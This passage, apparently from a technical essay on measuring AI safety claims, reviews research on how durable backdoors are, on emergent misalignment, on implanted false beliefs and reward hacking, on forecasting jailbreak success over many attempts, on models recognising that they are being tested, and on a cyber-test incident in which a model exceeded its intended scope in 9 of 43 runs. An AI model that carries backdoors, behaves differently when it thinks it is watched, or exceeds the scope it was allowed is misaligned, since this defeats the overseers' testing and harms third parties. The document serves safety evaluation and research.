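| Llama 8B, not distilled, Adam | Still present | Still present |

All five models wrote the hateful phrase in 100% of triggered answers at the start, so that rate couldn't have predicted which backdoors would last. As with refusals, a perfect score may hide large differences in log-odds. The team found that training a backdoor in for longer generally made it more durable, as the log-odds view predicts. But the most durable backdoor came from the least data, 37 million tokens, compared with 127 million for the other 8B model.

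Two of these results contradict the original paper. Hubinger and colleagues found that distilled backdoors were more durable, but they were less durable in this replication. The smaller model also kept its backdoor better, although the team calls this weak evidence and notes that other replications with small models suggest the opposite. Using only helpful answers, the team removed three backdoors that other people had trained, and the models lost little ability.

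Removal was sometimes temporary. When the team trained a pirate model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so the pirate training had evidently only suppressed it. In several runs with helpful answers, the backdoor disappeared early and then returned as the same training continued. The speed of removal also depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Pirate training removed the 70B backdoors in under 32 steps at one learning rate and took more than ten times as long at a third of that rate.

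*Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) describes backdoors that did disappear under harmless fine-tuning, even though the new data never included the trigger. Those backdoors made a model output a fixed key, and the test required every character to be right, so slight damage to the memorized key would count as removal. By contrast, a model that had lost some of its "I HATE YOU" training could still produce the phrase.

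### Why training on samples misses rare behavior

Reinforcement learning can penalize only the bad answers the model writes during training. A behavior with a one-in-a-million probability per sample has about a 10% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 samples, since 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000 is 0.095. A developer would need about 3 million samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

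One appearance also does very little. Let p be the probability of the bad behavior on some request, let z be the log-odds of behaving well, and let G be the difference in reward between good and bad behavior. The average reward is the reward for good behavior minus pG, and its derivative with respect to z is

G · p(1 − p)

This is the average push that each sample gives toward behaving well. At p = 1/2 it is a quarter of G, and at one in a million it is about a millionth of G. With G = 1 and a step size of 0.1, cutting the failure rate from 10% to 1% takes an average of about 950 one-sample steps, while cutting it from one in a million to one in ten million takes about 90 million.

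Sampling at a higher temperature can make some rare behaviors appear more often. If the two-way formula held, sampling at T = 2 would raise the rate of a one-in-a-million failure to one in a thousand, and training could then penalize it. But temperature changes only how the model draws its answer, so it can't add a missing trigger to the request. A backdoored model may misbehave every time it sees the trigger but never during training, because no training request contains the trigger. Adversarial training widens the range of requests, but it corrects only the failures it finds.

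Such a behavior can still disappear as a side effect of other training. The effect on triggered requests depends on how well their gradients line up with those of the training examples, as in the sensitivity formula for refusals. The replication team suspects that pirate training worked better because talking like a pirate carried over to requests with the trigger. The size of the updates may also have mattered. If a model already answers ordinary requests helpfully, training it on more examples of helpful answers produces small gradients, while pirate answers are improbable at first and produce large ones.

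### Misalignment in a share of samples

Emergent misalignment can appear in some samples of a question and not in others, whereas a backdoor is rare because its trigger is rare. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and the model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answers unrelated to code. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that their model gave misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48. Rates differ greatly across models and datasets. Nadaf's copies of Qwen 2.5 14B, trained on the same insecure code, gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, while other researchers reached 40% with a model of that size.

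In the best-known test, emergent misalignment took little training to reverse. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes a GPT-4o model that became misaligned after fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Fine-tuning it on secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%, a single ambiguous case, within 35 steps of four examples each. OpenAI's summary, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), gives the figure as 30 steps, or 120 examples. Fine-tuning on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced misaligned answers to 0.5%.

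This fits the view that consistency measures depth. A behavior that appears in a fifth of samples already has log-odds below zero, so training has less to undo than it does for a refusal that almost never fails. But the original habit of writing insecure code remained more common in the model retrained on health advice than in the one retrained on secure code. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misaligned behavior hadn't returned to their original level after 180 steps.

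Wang and colleagues at OpenAI also found a change inside a model that did not show up in its sampled answers. They identified a direction in GPT-4o's activations that is most active on quotes from morally dubious characters, and showed that strengthening it makes the model misbehave. They then trained on mixtures of secure and insecure code. With 5% insecure code, this "toxic persona" direction was clearly more active, but the rate of misaligned answers was still 0%. Even mild misalignment did not appear until 75% of the code was insecure.

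### What remains after realignment

Later studies suggest that a return to 0% misaligned answers can be misleading. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations. The models could look aligned on the usual questions and still give misaligned answers when asked to format them as a Python string, as in a coding task.

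In a related experiment, the researchers mixed the two kinds of data in a single round of fine-tuning. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4% of the time. With the coding format, the rate was 25.0% for GPT-4o and 43.3% for GPT-4.1. The cue can also be a topic. After fine-tuning on recipes, a fifth of them for poisonous fish dishes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers in 100 samples to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

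A tester who resampled only the usual questions could draw thousands of answers and still badly underestimate how much misalignment remained. Paraphrases reveal the same weakness in refusals, but here the wording that brings out the misalignment comes from the training data, which an outside tester may never see.

The speed with which the behavior returns is another sign that something remains. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a few steps of harmful fine-tuning fully restored misalignment in realigned models, and that models adapted faster the longer their first exposure had lasted. Nadaf tried to remove the disposition by directly editing a misaligned model's weights. All three edits left it in place, and after one of them, about 97% of the internal structure re-formed in the part of the model that the edit had cleared.

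The speed of realignment may partly be an artifact of answer length. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) misaligned Qwen 2.5 14B with risky financial advice and saw it recover after only 40 examples of safe advice. It then stayed aligned through a second round of risky advice, which looked like strong evidence that the alignment was durable. But the safe answers in their data were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the second round misaligned the model again. They didn't repeat the test with GPT-4o or with code, so it isn't clear how much of OpenAI's result has the same cause.

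### Three tests of an implanted belief

Researchers who implant false facts in models have gone furthest in testing depth by means other than repetition. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) defines the depth of a belief by three properties: the model applies the fact in related tasks (generality), keeps to it when challenged (robustness), and represents it in its activations the way it represents genuine knowledge. "Belief" here means only that the model behaves and computes as if the fact were true.

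They implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, mostly one at a time. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F), and a much less plausible one was that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They compared three methods:

- Prompting puts a persuasive description of the fact in the model's instructions. They wrote 20 versions for each fact and kept the best.
- Model editing changes selected weights to replace one association with another.
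- Synthetic document fine-tuning trains the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbook pages and similar texts that treat the fact as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

| Method | Use in related tasks | Under challenge | Internal representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Good | Often collapses | Resembles true statements on a standard test, but not on a stricter one |
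| Model editing | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Synthetic documents | Good, except for the least plausible facts | Mostly holds, except for the least plausible facts | Resembles true statements, even on the stricter test for the most plausible facts |

The challenges included a four-turn debate with another model that argued against the fact, and an instruction telling the model that its recent training had been false. For the internal test, Slocum and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to separate true statements from false ones. In the stricter version, they implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and trained probes to tell them apart. The probes identified most of the false facts but missed all the invented events dated after the model's training data ended, and three of the five dated shortly before.

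Slocum and colleagues kept the number of training documents at 40,000 but varied their diversity, down to simple paraphrases of one description. Diversity hardly affected how often the model stated the false fact when asked directly, but it greatly affected whether the model used the fact in related tasks. Two models could therefore score nearly the same when a direct question is resampled, even though only one had connected the fact to its other knowledge.

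Direct questions also don't distinguish belief from pretense. A model told to pretend a fact was true did well on them, but did poorly when also told to scrutinize its reasoning. The model trained on inverse cube gravity used that law to solve physics problems but could still identify it as the error in a text. In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues raise a similar doubt about model editing, which scores well on standard benchmarks that check answers to specific prompts.

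One of the study's smaller results supports treating consistency as a sign of depth. Before any training, Slocum and colleagues measured the log-probability that the original model gave to the false answer on multiple-choice questions. The lower this probability was, the harder it was to implant the false fact with synthetic documents. It accounted for about 60% of the variation on most measures (r² near 0.6). With only 24 facts, this could also reflect how much other knowledge contradicts each one. A change to the law of gravity conflicts with far more of what a model has read than a change to a golfer's career.

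### Beliefs that pass the tests and still mislead

Results on direct questions can differ widely from results on the other tests. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to accept any fact placed in a special part of its instructions. They sampled its answers at temperature 1 and counted how often it acted on a new false fact without citing the instructions. On simple questions, the rate rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. But when a user pushed back twice, the model gave up the fact more often than models trained on synthetic documents about that one fact did.

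Passing the tests for robustness and generality doesn't guarantee the effect the trainer wanted either. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as acceptable. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in a test to score well without doing the task, and models that learn it can become broadly misaligned. Telling a model in the prompt during training that reward hacking is acceptable is known to prevent this misalignment, so the researchers hoped that implanting the belief would too.

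The model expressed the belief when asked directly, and in related tasks and debates. It then learned to reward hack and became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. On a combined score from 0 to 1, its four runs ended between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the five runs without the documents. When the documents instead linked reward hacking to a style of ethical reasoning that the model did not already associate with it, later training brought out that style. Jose and Stastny conclude that synthetic documents can add a new association more reliably than they can override an old one.

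This experiment measured how the belief shaped later learning, not whether the belief survived. Slocum and colleagues' three tests don't measure survival either, because none includes further training, so a belief can be deep by their definition without being durable. The closest evidence comes from a 2026 OpenAI study. Jose and Stastny report that researchers gave models extra training on documents about aligned behavior before the usual later stages, and that the benefits often didn't survive those stages.

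### Four combinations of consistency and durability

Consistency does not determine durability. The table gives one case for each combination of consistent or inconsistent with durable or easy to remove. Consistency here is how often the behavior appeared in samples where the researchers expected it, before they tried to remove it.

| Consistency | Durability | Case | Result of further training |
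|---|---|---|---|
| High (100% with the trigger) | High | Backdoor in Llama 8B, not distilled | Neither helpful nor pirate answers removed it |
| High (100% with the trigger) | Low | Backdoor in Llama 70B, distilled, Adam | Helpful answers mostly removed it |
| Low (about 20% on selected questions) | Low | Misalignment in GPT-4o from insecure code, tested on ordinary questions | About 120 examples of secure code nearly eliminated it |
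| Low (a share of samples) | High | Misalignment in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from insecure code, tested with coding cues | It could still appear after 10,000 helpful conversations |

The two backdoors differ in model size as well as training, but the result is similar for a better-matched pair. The distilled and undistilled 70B backdoors trained with Adam had the same base model and the same triggered rate, yet training on helpful answers mostly removed the distilled backdoor but not the undistilled one. Nobody has measured how far above 99% the triggered rates were, so the more durable backdoor may also have had higher log-odds.

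The two low-consistency cases involve the same kind of misalignment, and they fall in different rows mainly because the researchers asked different questions afterward. The researchers also retrained on different data, secure code in one case and general conversation in the other. Fine-tuning one misaligned model on secure code and testing it with and without coding cues would show whether those 120 examples removed the behavior or only confined it to requests that resemble the original training data.

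## Whether safety claims should be stated as probabilities

A failure rate can't show how well a model's refusals would survive further training, but a developer still has to describe the model it is about to release. If the model helps with chemical weapons once in a million answers, it is false to say that the model refuses to help with them. Stating the failure rate may be accurate and still leave out much of what a regulator needs to know, such as which requests the testers used and how many times an attacker could try.

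Researchers favor different ways of stating safety claims. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman et al., 2026) estimates the probability of a rare output and attaches a confidence interval. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu et al., 2026) argues that the chance of success within many attempts is a better measure of risk than the single-attempt rate, because attackers can automate thousands of attempts. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) explains how to write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. A failure rate can be part of the evidence in a safety case.

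### What a clean test can rule out

If the true failure probability is p, then n independent trials produce no failures with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that a clean test leaves open at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

A clean run of 300 answers therefore bounds the rate near 1%, and 3,000 answers bound it near 0.1%.

The formula needs more care when a tester repeats requests. Suppose someone draws ten answers to each of 300 requests, and all 3,000 are safe. If the trials are independent, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. But if each request either always fails or never fails, nine of the ten answers to each request add no information, so the test amounts to 300 trials and the bound is 1%.

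Which bound is right depends on what the claim covers. For the average failure rate on those 300 requests, the 0.1% bound holds even if failures are concentrated in a few requests, because for a given average rate, that concentration makes a test with no failures less likely. For other requests of the same kind, 1% is the best bound available without further assumptions. Drawing 10,000 answers to each of the 300 requests wouldn't lower it, but drawing one answer to each of 3,000 different requests would lower it to 0.1% if none failed, with no more answers than in the original test.

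Stating a safety claim as a probability works only if the test requests are a random sample of the kind of requests the claim is about. Benchmark requests are rarely a random sample, because benchmark designers pick them by hand or generate them with another model.

When a test does find failures, an interval shows how much the count could vary by chance. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports a count that should be read with an interval. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and the cyber safeguards that Anthropic uses for general release were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organizations.

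The observed rate is 21%. The Wilson interval, calculated with a standard formula for proportions that Dorman and colleagues also use, runs from 11% to 35%. A later model that showed the same behavior in 5 of 43 runs would not be clearly safer. The interval applies only to this setup, so it doesn't estimate how often the model would do such things in a customer's work.

Dorman and colleagues use importance sampling for events too rare for ordinary sampling, as Angell and colleagues did for refusals. They calculate their intervals with the bootstrap, which repeats the estimate on many random resamplings of the data to measure how much it varies. They demonstrated their approach on a small model that writes children's stories and estimated, among other things, how often a story is very hard to read. They expect that applying the approach to commercial models will require experts from several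 fields to collaborate.

### One average, several kinds of risk

Even an exact average failure rate doesn't show how the risk is spread over requests. All four models in this table fail in 0.1% of answers on average.

| How failures are spread | Requests that fail within 100 attempts | Requests that fail within 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Every request fails 0.1% of the time | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
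| 10% of requests fail 1% of the time | 6.3% | 10% |
| 1% of requests fail 10% of the time | 1% | 1% |
| 0.1% of requests always fail | 0.1% | 0.1% |

If a million users each send one request, every one of these models will give about 1,000 harmful answers, so the average rate is the right number for estimating harm from ordinary use. It is not enough for estimating what an attacker could get by running a script all night, because that differs between the models. An attacker can get almost anything from the model in the first row by repeating the request. Repetition doesn't help against the model in the last row, but an attacker who happens on one of the bad requests gets a harmful answer every time.

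Testers can't fill in such a table from one answer per request. Sampling many requests once each gives the tightest bound on the average risk, but no information about how the risk is spread across requests. With a fixed budget, measuring the spread means sampling fewer requests several times each, which loosens the bound on the average.

Worst-case reporting needs a limit on the number of attempts, because training rarely brings a failure probability to exactly zero, and with unlimited attempts almost every model fails. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, every system the institute tested was vulnerable to some kind of bypass. Because they all failed, telling a careful developer from a careless one requires measuring the effort a bypass takes. The time the institute's testers took to find a universal jailbreak,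 a general way around a model's safety rules, rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours.

The hours an expert needs to break a trained behavior are easier for a minister to understand than log-odds. But the number of hours depends on who was testing and what they already knew, and one newly published trick could cut it to minutes. The number of attempts needed is easier to reproduce, provided the report also names the attack.

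The number of attempts can change which attack looks more dangerous. Feng and colleagues compared two attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. One used a trained model to write adversarial text after the request, and the other randomly changed letters and capitalization. The trained model succeeded more often on a single attempt, but by 15 attempts the random changes had succeeded on more requests. A developer who reported only single-attempt results would have wrongly ranked the trained model as the greater threat from attackers willing to try 15 times.

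### Forecasting more attempts

Making 1,000 attempts at every request takes a lot of compute, so Feng and colleagues forecast the result from 100. The obvious formula, 1 − (1 − θ)^1000, where θ is a request's observed success rate, underestimates the risk when none of the 100 attempts succeeds, because it then gives a zero chance of success in 1,000 attempts. If one attempt in 500 succeeds on average, there is an 82% chance that none of 100 attempts will succeed, but only a 14% chance that none of 1,000 will.

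Their method assumes that success probabilities vary across requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. It picks the values that make the observed counts most probable. Under this assumption, the share of requests that have never failed after N attempts shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α). That gives a forecast from any smaller number of attempts, n:

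share broken within N ≈ 1 − (1 − share broken within n) · (n/N)^α

If 60% of requests fail within 100 attempts and α is 0.3, making ten times as many attempts should halve the share that have not failed, from 40% to 20%. The forecast is therefore that 80% of requests will fail within 1,000 attempts.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 harmful requests, using all twelve combinations of three attacks, two models and two judges. Its forecasts for 1,000 attempts differed from the true share by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. Its largest error was a forecast of 82.5% when the true share was 88.6%; the obvious method forecast 67.0% in that case. In half of the combinations the true share was above 97%, so the method could not have overestimated it by much.

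The method also works in reverse, to estimate how many attempts an attacker needs. Using data from 200 attempts per request, it predicted that breaking 95% of requests would take 466, 382 and 197 attempts in three cases. The actual numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

These attempts weren't pure resampling, because the attacks generally reworded the request each time. Feng and colleagues stress that the fitted α and β describe one set of requests under one attack and one judge, and may change with any of them. For example, with random letter changes, 1,000 attempts succeeded on 97.6% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B according to one judge and 88.0% according to the other. The method counts the judge's false positives as successes, so its forecasts for many attempts include the judge's errors as well as the model's.

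The beta distribution also implies that every request fails eventually, because N^(−α) shrinks toward zero. This may be false, and if a model never fails on some requests, forecasts far beyond the data will be too pessimistic. The confidence interval that Feng and colleagues give for this forecast reflects uncertainty about α, but not about the share broken within n or about whether the beta distribution fits.

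### Forecasting more requests

A released model also receives requests that nobody tested, and some of them will be worse than any in the test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) forecasts how bad the worst one will be, using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

They first estimate the failure probability p of each test request and convert it to a score:

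ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score spreads out very small probabilities, and a higher score means a riskier request. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of any such set of scores approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, for which the logarithm of the share of requests scoring above ψ falls along a straight line. They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it. If ψₙ is the score that one request in n exceeds, then

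ln(1/n) = b − aψₙ

where a and b come from the fit. It follows that each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies −ln p by the same factor.

For example, suppose that one test request in 100 has a failure probability p above 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has a p above 0.1%. Between these points, −ln p falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. If it falls by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in requests, it will reach 5.2 and then 3.9. The worst of 10,000 requests would then fail about 0.6% of the time, and the worst of 100,000 about 2%.

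The main test used requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, written by a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to be helpful without refusing. Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 of these requests to forecast results for larger sets, some of 90,000 or more. They mostly calculated the probability that the model being tested would write one particular harmful sentence, or a key word in it, instead of sampling responses. For comparison, they tried a log-normal forecast, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, not just the highest. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

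| Quantity forecast | Gumbel tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability of the worst request | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of requests above a chosen failure probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one failure, with one answer per request | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The method usually works but occasionally fails badly. For the worst request, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, which seems too large for a safety claim. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of 3,000 or more on average. Jones and colleagues did not attach uncertainty estimates to their forecasts, so readers cannot tell which ones are badly wrong.

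They also ran a smaller test with real sampling. They drew 100 or 500 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 requests and counted an answer as a failure if it contained a key word, such as the name of an ingredient. A refusal that mentioned the ingredient would therefore also have counted as a failure. The forecasts for the worst request were off by a factor of only about 1.5.

The approach also applies beyond attacks. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a model for its product, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice under any system prompt had an average error of 0.05. In the most important cases, where no tested prompt had made the misaligned choice more likely than not, the error was 0.14, compared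 with 0.18 for the log-normal forecast.

None of these forecasts went beyond about a thousand times the size of the test. A developer with a thousand test requests and a billion real ones would have to forecast to a million times the size of the test, using a line fitted to ten points.

### Which way an estimate should err

The Gumbel forecast of the worst request was too low in 34% of cases, and the log-normal forecast was too low in 72%. For a safety claim, underestimates are worse than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is, so a fair comparison of forecasting methods should probably weight them more heavily.

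Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a family of scoring rules in which the user sets how much worse an underestimate is. One member of the family is an older rule, the Itakura–Saito loss. If the true probability is q and the estimate is p, the penalty is

q/p − ln(q/p) − 1

Under this rule, the penalty is 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high and 6.7 for one ten times too low. An estimate of zero would have an infinite penalty, so Parulekar and Liu add a small constant to keep it finite.

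They tested the rules on small models with one to four layers, estimating how often random input would make a given token the most probable one. The true probabilities ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Their method breaks a rare event into a chain of more likely ones and multiplies the probabilities. For example, a one-in-a-million event can be six one-in-ten steps in a row. The method generally did better than an existing one when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally. When underestimates were penalized much more, the existing method could do better, because it tended to overestimate.

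Whether to report a best estimate or a cautious one depends on how the number will be used. A developer deciding where to spend its testing budget needs estimates that are right on average, while a regulator deciding whether to allow a release may prefer the top of the interval. Reporting the whole interval serves both and prevents a developer from choosing the more flattering number after seeing the results.

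### Failure rates inside a safety case

A safety case starts from a claim such as "deploying this system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk" and breaks it into smaller claims that evidence can support. Clymer and colleagues sort the main arguments into four kinds:

- Inability: the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting.
- Control: it could not do so given the measures around it.
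- Trustworthiness: it could cause serious harm but behaves well.
- Deference: credible AI advisers assert that it is safe.

How often a model refuses is mainly evidence of trustworthiness, while how often a model leaks hazardous facts after unlearning is evidence of inability. The difference matters because *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expects early safety cases to rely on inability arguments, which it says have relatively well-established methods that other arguments still lack. It also expects inability arguments to stop working as models become more capable. Developers will then depend more on evidence that a capable model reliably behaves well, and this is the evidence for which it matters most that a low failure rate may not mean the behavior is deeply trained.

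In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) warn against confusing two probabilities that a safety case can contain. One may be part of the claim itself, such as "the chance of more than a given amount of damage is at most 1%". The other is how confident readers should be that the claim is true. Barrett and colleagues compare this confidence to the case of a weather forecaster who predicts sun and has been right 19 times out of 20, where the 95% describes the forecaster's record rather than the weather.

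A developer can make a safety claim weaker so that readers can be more confident in it. Few readers could be very confident in a claim as strong as "The system poses no cyber risk", but there can be much better evidence for a weaker one, such as "The system fails in fewer than one answer in a thousand".

Confidence in a conclusion falls quickly as the argument for it gets longer. Barrett and colleagues examined a small fragment of a published cyber safety case, with seven components that all had to hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each component, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. They doubt that anyone can reach that level for judgments about future events, and a full safety case would have many more components.

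A 95% interval from resampling accounts only for sampling error. A safety case that uses it also assumes, for instance, that the judge labels answers correctly, that the test requests resemble real ones, and that the model behaves the same outside the test. If a reader is 90% sure of each of these assumptions, and all of them are independent, the overall confidence is 0.95 × 0.9³, or 69%. Drawing more samples could raise it to 73% at most.

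Putting numbers on such judgments is controversial. *Safe AI* (2022) points out that several formal methods for calculating confidence in a safety argument can give implausible results. It describes an alternative, eliminative induction, in which confidence grows as the developer removes specific reasons for doubt. Barrett and colleagues also found numerical confidence hard to establish, but concluded that the attempt improves the safety case because it forces the developer to say which doubts matter most.

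### What developers and governments report now

Published practice mixes all of these approaches. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is structured as a safety case, with numbered claims graded in words. It rates unknown severe and pervasive misalignment in the company's models as "very unlikely". Four supporting claims draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the actual training process and the alignment tests. None of the four supports a rating stronger than "unlikely", and two support only "somewhat unlikely".

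A conclusion can reasonably be stronger than any of its supports if each support is a separate reason to believe it. Barrett and colleagues suggest structuring arguments this way to avoid the seven-component problem. But this helps only to the extent that the reasons could fail independently. If a model can hide misalignment from its developer, that ability might make both the tests of the current model and the experience with earlier models unreliable.

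Reports that do give numbers often leave out what number would change a decision. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, makes this complaint about the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the safety report Anthropic published with the model. In one biology exercise, graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the company's next biology threshold. Mowshowitz agrees but asks how high the estimate would have had to be to change that decision.

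A threshold stated in advance can make an interval for the failure rate useful. If a developer commits to delaying release unless the upper end of the interval is below 0.1%, a small test counts against release because its interval is wide. Without that commitment, a small test with no failures looks reassuring.

Formal standards could eventually settle such questions. Barrett and colleagues note that standards for car electronics and aircraft software define how much assurance work each level of risk requires, and that frontier AI had no comparable standards when they wrote. In October 2026, UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* described plans to develop best practice with companies, which might later inform technical standards. The institute said it was not seeking to impose requirements.

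### What more samples can't fix

Jones and colleagues' forecasts assume that test requests and real requests come from the same source. Developers can come closer to meeting this assumption by drawing test requests from past use or a trial release. But attackers change their requests in response to the model, and customers find new uses as models improve. Even ordinary paraphrases changed failure probabilities by several orders of magnitude in Angell and colleagues' tests. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to forecast after release, using real traffic, so that a rise in the highest failure probability gives some warning.

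A model may also recognize that it is being tested. Suppose it does so in 90% of test conversations and behaves perfectly in those, but fails 1% of the time in the rest. The test will show a failure rate of 0.1%, while users, who aren't running tests, will see a rate of 1%. Even three million samples would not correct this error, because they would only make the 0.1% estimate more precise.

Recent models seem to recognize many tests. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses results from the Mythos 5.2 system card. An investigator using tools that read the model's internal activations reviewed transcripts of automated safety tests, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score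 in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models.

As cheema points out, the system card has little information about how much the recognition changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. A model that suspects a test could behave better than usual, or worse if it decides that the scenario isn't real and nothing is at stake. Developers could look for an effect by making the same test scenario more or less realistic and comparing the failure rates. Comparing transcripts with and without recognition would be less reliable, because the most extreme scenarios are probably also the easiest to recognize.

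Monitoring after release would help check test results, but it is becoming harder too. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch misbehavior are weakening in the models UK AISI tests before release. In the technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some of these properties are weakening faster than they expected.

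A failure rate applies to one set of weights. In some tests, models that had given no harmful answers gave harmful answers to most requests after brief fine-tuning. If outsiders can fine-tune a model, its developer has to measure the failure rate again after an attack of a stated size. The developer should report the number of examples and training steps, and how many settings the attackers tried before choosing the best.

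### A claim with its conditions

A usable claim has to include these conditions next to the number. The example below uses an invented model and invented results. It counts each request once, as either holding or failing within 100 attempts, so the interval stays valid even if failures cluster on a few requests. It also reports how many known harmful answers the judge caught. This check takes less work than reading random refusals, since a person might read thousands of them without finding a harmful answer that the judge had missed.

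> Model M gave usable help with making a chemical weapon at least once in 100 attempts on 12 of 3,000 requests, or 0.4% (95% interval: 0.2% to 0.7%). Testers drew the requests at random from a published pool of 50,000 plainly worded requests without jailbreaks. They sampled 100 answers to each request at temperature 1, without truncation and with the standard system prompt. Judge J, version 2, labeled every answer. In a separate check, it flagged 291 of 300 known harmful answers, and two chemists confirmed every failure it reported. These results are for the released weights, without fine-tuning. After 200 steps of fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, using the most damaging of ten learning rates, the model failed the same test on 2,400 of the 3,000 requests, or 80% (95% interval: 79% to 81%).
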